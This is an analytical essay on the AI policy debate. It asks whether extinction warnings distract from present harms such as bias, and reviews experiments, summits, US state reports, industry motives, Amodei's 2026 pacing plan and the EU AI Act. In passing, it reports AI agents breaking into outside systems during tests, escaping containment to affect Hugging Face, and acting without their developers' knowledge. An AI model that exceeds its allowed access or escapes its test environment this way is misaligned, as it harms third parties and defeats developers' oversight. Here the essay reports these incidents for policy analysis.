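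People who read the headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it, as intended. Six of the seven results for immediate harms also show more concern, where the distraction hypothesis predicts less, although only one of the six is significant. In the third experiment, all the groups rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

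One exception, in the second experiment, fits poorly with the paper's title. People who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but a gap of 0.001 means little. The lower rating is also what one would expect if extinction made other harms look small by comparison.

The third experiment is the best reason to discount this result. It used the same question with more people and found a rise of 0.11. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. But the third experiment recruited only Americans, while half the participants in the second were British, so a real effect among Britons remains possible. The paper's text reports no "consistent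 evidence" of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than its title makes.

### Why this says little about legislators

Participants in these experiments could rate both kinds of harm at 9 out of 10 without giving anything up, but legislators have limited time. A committee chair who uses the only free hearing date in June for extinction can't use it for deepfakes. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, officials and party leaders for years, whereas participants read five headlines and answered straight away. One way attention to existential risk could lead politicians to neglect present harms is by making voters care less about them. The experiments make this less likely, because participants' concern about present harms mostly didn't fall.

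Longer exposure might have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from about 50% to about 70%, though the average rose by only 6 percentage points. The audience had chosen to come, and there was no control group. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about present harms, so the survey can't show whether people who became more afraid of extinction also became less concerned about bias.

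When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic, wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the distraction had occurred neither in individual opinions nor among the coalitions that lobby governments. He cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, after which he saw campaigners for AI safety and campaigners for AI ethics benefit from each other's work.

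### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald for evidence beyond opinion surveys. Grunewald examined whether interest in present harms changed after existential risk became a major news story that spring. He worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the existential side of the debate.

In one part of his analysis, Grunewald used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how searches for a topic changed when searches about existential risk rose, after allowing for interest in AI generally. He measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each series normally varies. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 (95% range 0.1 to 0.4). Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 (95%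 range 0.1 to 0.5). For most other topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

The fall in copyright searches fits the distraction hypothesis, but it is hard to interpret because people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. A larger problem is that the causal model assumes general interest in AI is the only common cause of searches about existential risk and searches about present harms. A televised hearing that covered both extinction and bias would break that assumption, because it would increase both kinds of search without either causing the other. Grunewald accepted that the model was inaccurate and called the evidence weak. Interest in existential risk also dropped back after the spring, so the data cover only a short burst of attention, and several years of it could have a different effect.

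Grunewald also found that well-known critics, such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst. This may be because journalists who covered the warnings looked for someone to dispute them. If so, the warnings brought these critics a larger audience, though perhaps mostly for their views on extinction.

He listed grants that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large American funders, made in 2023 to organisations that work on present harms. On 1 November that year, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work, without saying when they would spend it. These sums make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they probably decided on some of this money before the extinction statement. The evidence stops in 2023 and does not cover staff, so the third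 version of the hypothesis remains almost untested.

Grunewald ended by doubting that the question deserved so much effort. He argued that if people agreed on how large each risk was, they would stop arguing about whether one distracts from the other. He is probably right about most of the dispute. But someone who already thinks extinction is a serious possibility still has reason to ask whether campaigning about it leaves borrowers and job applicants less protected.

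### Three summits

Governments have discussed existential risk most prominently at international summits. The British government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By Grunewald's count, three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The other covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality.

ConservativeHome, a website for supporters of Britain's then-governing Conservative Party, published an article complaining that the summit had "jettisoned real-world concerns". The article said the focus on frontier AI came at the expense of unemployment and inequality, so this complaint was not confined to the political left.

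The organisers had explained beforehand that their choice was not meant to minimise misinformation, bias or job losses, which they thought existing international processes and each country's own institutions could address best. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, and compare it with climate summits, which deal with global warming and leave local air pollution to others. The comparison is only partly convincing, because many present harms also cross borders. A company can train a model in one country, pay workers in a second to label its data, and sell it to employers in a third.

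*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest academic case against this kind of agenda. Eleven of its twelve authors worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The paper describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the speculative risks that dominate international discussions such as Bletchley and the G7's Hiroshima process. It argues that the focus on catastrophe has drawn attention away from urgent social and ethical problems.

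To show what governments were overlooking, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, which range from damage to individuals to damage to the natural world. The review establishes that there was plenty of research on present harms for the Bletchley summit to discuss. However, they didn't analyse the summit's documents in the same way, and the newest paper they reviewed dates from October 2023, the month before the summit. A gap between the research and the agenda also doesn't show that existential risk drew attention away from present harms. Governments might have ignored data workers and water use just as much if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

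Within about fifteen months of Bletchley, existential risk was no longer central to the official summit programme. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and organised it around public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and took "people, planet and progress" as its guiding themes, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven areas of work. These programmes gave more room to jobs and inclusion, but also to investment and economic growth. Each host chose an agenda that suited its own politics, and three summits are too few to separate that influence from any effect of the debate about extinction.

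### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The clearest case of a government body giving up work on a present harm is the British AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. DSIT (2025), the department in charge of it, called the change a "reset". According to Computer Weekly, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks.

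Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on "serious AI risks with security implications". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A written statement to Parliament on the same day (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025) added that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. So the institute kept a version of the loss-of-control problem in its focus and left bias out, as the distraction hypothesis would predict.

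Other details fit the hypothesis less well. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, and according to eWeek, the institute was setting up a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The government had divided risks by whether they threatened security, and both groups included harms that already occur.

Concern about existential risk is also only one possible reason for the change. Fortune (2025) likened Kyle's message to other calls that week to be less risk-averse about AI, and quoted him saying that the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy". A minister who wanted growth, or better relations with a US administration hostile to talk of AI bias, could have made the same decision without considering extinction. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research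 group known for its work on present harms, objected mainly to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It was worried about the military's influence.

People also disagree about how much changed. According to Fortune, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. eWeek called the announcement a significant departure, because in 2023 the institute's stated goal had been to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Both could be right if the institute had promised to study bias but had done little research on it. A count of its staff and publications on bias before and after February 2025 would show how much of this work it gave up.

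### What legislators and journalists discuss

The evidence from American states differs from the evidence from Bletchley. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI, nearly all of them from 2023 or later. They compared the risks in these reports with those in the research papers behind the AI Risk Repository, a large public catalogue.

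| Risk | Research papers that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |

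Not one of the 18 reports mentions AI pursuing its own goals, the idea at the centre of the argument for existential risk. Here the visibility gap runs the other way, since the committees discussed bias about as often as researchers did and ignored loss of control. (For mass harm, the paper gives 16% in one place and 13% in another. Three reports out of 18 would be just under 17%, and no whole number of reports gives 13%.)

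The reports also pay little attention to the environment and to concentrated power, which critics of the existential framing often call neglected. The reports never discuss existential risk, so it could have drawn attention away from these subjects only indirectly, by shaping what the committees had read elsewhere. Migineishvili and colleagues point to other influences. The reports cover AI's benefits in more depth than its risks in nearly every sector, and of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and 3 from civic groups.

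Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, reached a similar conclusion about the US Senate after analysing six hearings on AI that a judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Existential risk had a fair chance to dominate, because the witnesses included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had both signed the letter calling for a pause. Yet two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. Leach found that senators took up three ideas from industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America's values and its lead over China depend on it.

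In Leach's account, talk of future benefits drew attention away from the harm that AI was already doing, and the sense of inevitability drew attention away from the proposed pause. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, dismissed the pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen". If this is right, people worried about extinction and people worried about bias were both losing to a third group, who wanted AI to develop quickly. But Leach set out to study the industry's influence, and didn't count mentions of extinction or compare hearings with and without them.

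Existential risk gets less news coverage than the debate about it might suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to classify the harms in news articles and put only about 3.5% of those harms under existential risk, although *Nature* and others have blamed alarming stories for crowding out real problems. A simple count treats all stories alike, however, and a few on front pages could matter more to a minister than hundreds on inside pages.

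Experts haven't converged on one kind of risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three areas, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each area would have received 12.5%, so even the top three were chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

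### A study that could settle it

All this evidence about governments is weak, because it shows only what a summit, a committee or a newspaper discussed at one point in time, not what it would have discussed if existential risk had received less attention.

A better study would follow several dozen legislatures and regulators from about 2018 to the present. For each month, researchers would record the hearing hours, bills, consultations and enforcement cases devoted to present harms, existential risk, AI's benefits and national security. They would need amounts as well as shares, as the committee example showed. They would also need to record work unrelated to AI, since time spent on existential risk may have replaced time spent on other subjects, such as farm subsidies.

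The researchers could then use sudden bursts of attention to existential risk, such as the one around the extinction statement of May 2023. They could compare the committees that took up existential risk soon afterwards with those that didn't. If the distraction hypothesis is right, work on present harms should have grown more slowly in the committees that took it up. The comparison would be fair only if both groups were already following similar trends, because a committee keen on AI in general will probably do more work on every AI topic. Several years of earlier records would let the researchers check this.

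Testing whether existential risk draws money and staff away from present harms would require separate records of funding and staffing. Funders that support both kinds of work would be the most informative, because a foundation that has only ever paid for research on extinction can't move money away from bias. For regulators, job descriptions and budgets would show whether new frontier AI posts were created in addition to existing teams or replaced people who had been handling complaints.

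The hardest part might be deciding what counts as attention to existential risk and what counts as attention to present harms. A hearing on whether developers should test their models before release could cover bias, cyberattacks and loss of control. Researchers would find more distraction if they classed it as existential and less if they classed it as a present harm, so they would have to set the rule before looking at the results.

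## Whose interests does each framing serve?

Critics often question the motives behind warnings about extinction because the companies that issue them also sell AI. They suspect these companies of trying to avoid scrutiny or to write the rules in their own favour. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The practical framing also benefits anyone who wants to build AI models without interference when it leads lawmakers to look only at what banks and employers do with those models.

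### What the critics' charges predict

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, accuses AI companies of changing the subject. Nicolas Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) starts with the American cigarette executives who decided in 1953 to answer the evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives direct attention to future threats instead. In 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

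His chronology has gaps. He sees duplicity in executives such as Elon Musk signing the March 2023 pause letter and then ignoring it. Musk did launch an AI company within months, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind never signed the letter. ChatGPT had also alarmed politicians by then, regardless of what executives said about it. And the final AI Act included duties for general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal lacked, which would be an odd result of a campaign to escape regulation.

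In a 2023 essay for Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo suggested that advertising could be a motive for warning about extinction. He reasoned that AI capable of ending human existence must be very powerful, so businesses and governments will fear being left without it. Calo thought most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere, but he expected their concern to require little of the industry beyond some vague white papers, a few workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

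Other critics worry that the cost of compliance favors large companies. If a compulsory safety audit cost $10 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The large company might support the audit because it hurts smaller rivals more.

Each charge implies something about how companies behave.

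| Charge | What companies would do if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise AI's power | Warn when they want investors, and hide embarrassing failures | Publishing failures, or giving up income because of the danger |
| Warnings move scrutiny to the future | Talk about distant dangers and resist binding rules now | Asking for binding rules on themselves now |
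| Warnings lead to rules that only large firms can meet | Support costly rules that also cover small rivals | Opposing such rules, or supporting exemptions for small firms |
| The practical framing protects model development | Ask lawmakers to regulate uses, then resist strict rules on uses too | Accepting strict rules on uses |

### Advertising, or an awkward admission?

The timing of the latest warnings is consistent with the charge that they are advertising. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development while his company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) notes that the company was also boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay the share sale.

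The companies' disclosures about themselves are harder to explain as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The reports show how well the agents can hack, but a bank's risk manager would also learn from them that the developer couldn't contain its own product. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, yet finds that companies' risk reports often reveal things that embarrass them. TechRadar's *The big AI 'slowdown' battle explained* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was postponing its share sale because of safety fears. Delaying a share sale would be an expensive way to advertise, although outsiders have only his word for the reason.

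Critics charge that warnings about extinction move scrutiny to the future. In AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp explain why this would suit companies. They argue that extinction poses no near-term threat to anyone's business, since profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone.

They are right about the disaster, but rules to prevent it, such as a limit on how fast a company could improve its models, might reduce the company's income within a year. Their explanation therefore accounts for a company that responds to the danger with research grants, but it doesn't account well for one that asks for binding limits on itself. In 2023, OpenAI was closer to the first kind. Altman signed the extinction statement but, as Calo noticed, he also warned the EU that OpenAI would leave if regulation became too burdensome.

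Foundations also have an interest in how AI risk is framed. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent $336 million on AI safety research, ran a fellowship that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The fellowship gave people who worry about extinction access to lawmakers. But a foundation and an AI company can want different things, and the placement doesn't show that the adviser helped the companies.

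### Who lobbied for rules on models?

Developers have used the practical framing to argue against model-level rules. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI said that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people might put it to high-risk uses. On that view, the duties should fall mainly on whoever uses the model for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large stakes in AI, has urged American lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development.

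California's 2024 catastrophic-risk bill, which the governor vetoed, tested the companies' positions. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, OpenAI partly because it preferred federal rules to state ones. Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred, and then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed a milder successor in 2025.

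The 2024 bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have done little to keep start-ups out and is poor evidence of a plot against small firms. Karpf suggests a subtler advantage for Anthropic, which wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing it already does. A company that already has a safety team loses little from such a law, while a competitor without one has to catch up. The capture argument therefore explains Anthropic's position better than those of OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose opposition looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation.

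Much of the industry's campaign money has also gone to opponents of regulation. *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a partisan National Memo article from September 2026, says the industry has spent millions through political committees that oppose federal rules and want companies to police themselves.

### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued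 that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He admitted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, presumably because competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back.

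AI company employees proposed this before Amodei did, in a July 2026 letter that he links to from the phrase "pacing the frontier". Many AI company employees own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money, and they don't decide what their employers lobby for. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn in September that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is hard to explain as a sales technique.

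Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But agreeing committed Altman and Musk to little, since neither endorsed the whole plan, and Musk's company had raised $20 billion to expand, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

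Karpf complains that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race. Whether a speed limit would benefit Anthropic depends on its design. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's scores 80. Letting every company improve by 10 points a year keeps the gap at 20, while caping all models at 110 lets the rival catch up. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, which protect whoever is ahead, and wrote that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Still, by accepting such limits, a leading company that expected its own AI to speed up its research would give up a chance to extend its lead.

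An Anthropic co-founder wanted companies to set voluntary standards together while legislators worked on laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This could easily lead to regulatory capture, because legislators short of time and expertise may copy the standards the industry has already written.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answered some of this in November by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on AI that improves itself. In thezvi's excerpts, Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulators would probably ask instead for a weak federal law that overrode the states and blocked lawsuits.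 But Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", so he wants limits under which Anthropic can continue to develop and sell AI.

### "Hoax", "fearmongering" and "panic"

President Trump rejected the warnings. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies' support for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan Horse".

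The two men's suspicions conflict, because companies using strong rules as a Trojan horse would expect to profit from them, not be bankrupted by them. Trump has interests of his own. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, and that he announced a $500 billion AI venture days into his second term.

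Trump argued that existing criminal and civil law could deal with bad uses of AI. But his administration has not always strengthened that law. Four months after he returned to office, the CFPB withdrew its circular on explaining automated refusals. One would expect this if the practical framing were mainly a reason to leave companies alone, although one withdrawn circular can't establish that. By the end of September he had signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, so he did not oppose all new safeguards.

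China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay an example of "fearmongering". BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) presents the remark as a reply to his call to curb China's AI. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) quotes a state newspaper that described the essay as a "Cold War playbook", and adds that Chinese leaders have themselves issued warnings about AI. Beijing was objecting to a trade restriction that would hurt Chinese companies and help Anthropic. It had not ruled out extinction, though headlines could give readers that impression.

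Some commentators think the danger is exaggerated. Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that AI is a set of tools with different uses in medicine, commerce or defence, rather than a single thing to regulate, and that existing laws, with some changes, can handle them. He finds it significant that Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law aggressively under President Biden, seem to agree.

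Lind makes too much of this agreement. Khan wrote that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or unvetted products, but also that new efforts should go ahead "alongside enforcing existing laws". An AI executive might fear her version of the practical framing more than a risk assessment. How much the practical framing helps companies depends on whether anyone enforces the rules it relies on, and Khan and Trump differ greatly on enforcement.

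Another complaint is that the warnings are vague. A commentator for RealClearWorld (2026) wrote in February that people who predicted disaster rarely explained how it would happen, a reasonable objection to much of what had appeared by then. Amodei's botnet prediction is specific enough to test by September 2027, though it describes a catastrophe far short of extinction.

### What a motive can and can't show

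A company's motive to exaggerate AI risk makes its warnings weaker evidence, but it doesn't make them false. For example, someone might think there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. They might also expect a company to warn of the danger 90% of the time if it is real, and still to do so 80% of the time if it isn't, because warnings attract investors. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, leading to 90 warnings, and absent in the other 900, leading to 720. Only 90 of the 810 warnings would be correct, so hearing one should raise the person's estimate from 10% to about 11%.

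Suppose instead that warnings hurt a company so much that it would issue one in only a tenth of the safe situations. There would be 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so your estimate should rise to 50%. This is why a resignation or a postponed share sale gives outsiders stronger evidence than an essay does. The company's motive doesn't push the estimate below 10% in either case. Someone who distrusts Amodei completely should ignore what he says and look at other evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, rather than conclude that AI is safe.

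The same reasoning applies to people who oppose regulation. New Humanist's essay on emergency powers observes that Peter Thiel was easy to dismiss when he warned that frightened governments might overregulate AI, because he had invested in AI companies. His investments are a reason to want better evidence than his word, but fear can produce bad laws.

A speaker's motives matter more when they propose a policy than when they describe a risk. Even if Amodei is right about the risk, many policies might reduce it, and he has reason to prefer those that cost Anthropic least or its competitors most. Readers can test a proposal by asking who pays for it, who can enforce it, and whether it would still work if the company that proposed it stopped cooperating.

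Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one. He thinks evaluators would more likely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

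Amodei's November proposal to make evaluators a legal requirement answers part of this objection, but it still matters who pays them and who can dismiss them. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic may have been justified in redacting parts of METR's November report, but a bank can't decide what its supervisor can report.

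## Which laws has each framing produced, and what became of them?

Legislators in Europe and America have passed laws under each framing, but they softened or postponed many of the strictest duties before anyone had to comply. Evaluators at AI companies still lack the legal powers of bank supervisors.

Fear of catastrophe has mostly produced model-level rules, and practical concerns have mostly produced use-level ones.

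| Framing | Rule | Harm | Who has the duty | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | Computing-power threshold | Disasters caused by very capable models | Developer | Training that uses more than a set amount of computing | Extra duties, such as testing and reporting |
| Existential | Pre-release testing | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Developer | A planned release | Safeguards, or no release |
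| Existential | Outside audit | A developer that breaks its own safety plan | Developer, which hires the auditor | A fixed date, often once a year | A report and corrections |
| Practical | Bias testing | Discrimination | Lender, employer or their supplier | Use in decisions about people | Changes to the system, or an end to its use |
| Practical | Notice | Decisions that people can't understand or challenge | Firm that uses the system | A refusal, or a conversation with a chatbot | Reasons, and a chance to correct errors |
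| Practical | Human review | Wrong automated decisions | Firm that uses the system | An appeal | A fresh decision |
| Practical | Conduct rules | Market abuse, unfair treatment of customers | Licensed firm | Misleading orders or bad outcomes | Fines and compensation |

The computing-power threshold is the oddest of these because it doesn't measure harm at all. It counts the arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For language models, a common estimate is

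operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it in advance, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. But the measure becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, which is well below California's threshold, and would have the same abilities.

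### Europe's two tracks

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both kinds of rule. Its first track follows the Commission's original proposal and sorts AI systems by use. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, justifies this on the practical ground that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so they can't easily tell whether it treated a job applicant unfairly. The Act now bans nine practices, including social scoring.

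A company that supplies a system for a high-risk use, such as credit scoring, must manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, keep records, and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must monitor its performance and assign competent staff to oversee it.

The second track regulates general-purpose models themselves. Their developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations.

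"Systemic risk" in the Act covers more than existential risk, including large-scale damage to public health, security or fundamental rights. But the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance names four risks they must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that sells to Europeans therefore already has to consider loss of control, which none of the American state committees' reports mentioned.

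### Why did the EU postpone only one track?

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026, as scheduled.

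Borrowers and job applicants have to wait for protections while the rules for frontier models go ahead. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute this delay to the late preparation of technical standards and the late creation of national authorities, which made compliance harder than legislators had expected. The delay may therefore not be a victory for the existential framing, although it looks like one.

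On the first track, a supplier of hiring software needs to know how accurate its product must be and how to test it for bias, but the European standards bodies that were supposed to provide the answers missed their deadline. The second track relies on the code of practice, which experts appointed by the Commission finished in July 2025. The AI Office in Brussels alone enforces that track's rules, against a small number of developers, while the first track needs working authorities in 27 countries and covers thousands of firms.

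Lobbying probably helped secure the delay, but it can't easily explain why only the duties for high-risk uses were delayed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause on both those duties and the ones for general-purpose models. They got most of what they wanted for high-risk uses but nothing comparable for general-purpose models.

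Missing standards don't fully explain the changes either. Legal 500 points out that legislators chose fixed dates instead of linking the duties to the publication of standards, so the duties won't apply until December 2027 even if the standards are ready months earlier. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that needed no standards. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

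Economic worries fit these details better. Raposo (2026), a law scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that politicians promoted the Omnibus as "simplification" and a defence of Europe's competitiveness. She considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gave itself more time.

The Omnibus also added a ban aimed at a present harm, which suggests that the EU was still interested in regulating such harms. AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material became illegal on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

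Framing explains the second track's existence better than its timing. Legislators added the track while ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 were in the news. Once both tracks were law, their progress depended mostly on whether anyone had set up what was needed to implement them.

### The AI Office's first cases

On 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had broken out of their tests.

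Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission still didn't know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, which limits how much a reporting duty can help, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

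Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since the models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing, but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That reading is convenient for the Commission because it makes the law apply exactly when containment fails. The Act's text partly supports it, since developers must reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But if the duty begins only after an agent has escaped, it comes too late to make developers build a better test environment. The Act is least clear about the period before release, which is the period that most worries people who fear loss of control.

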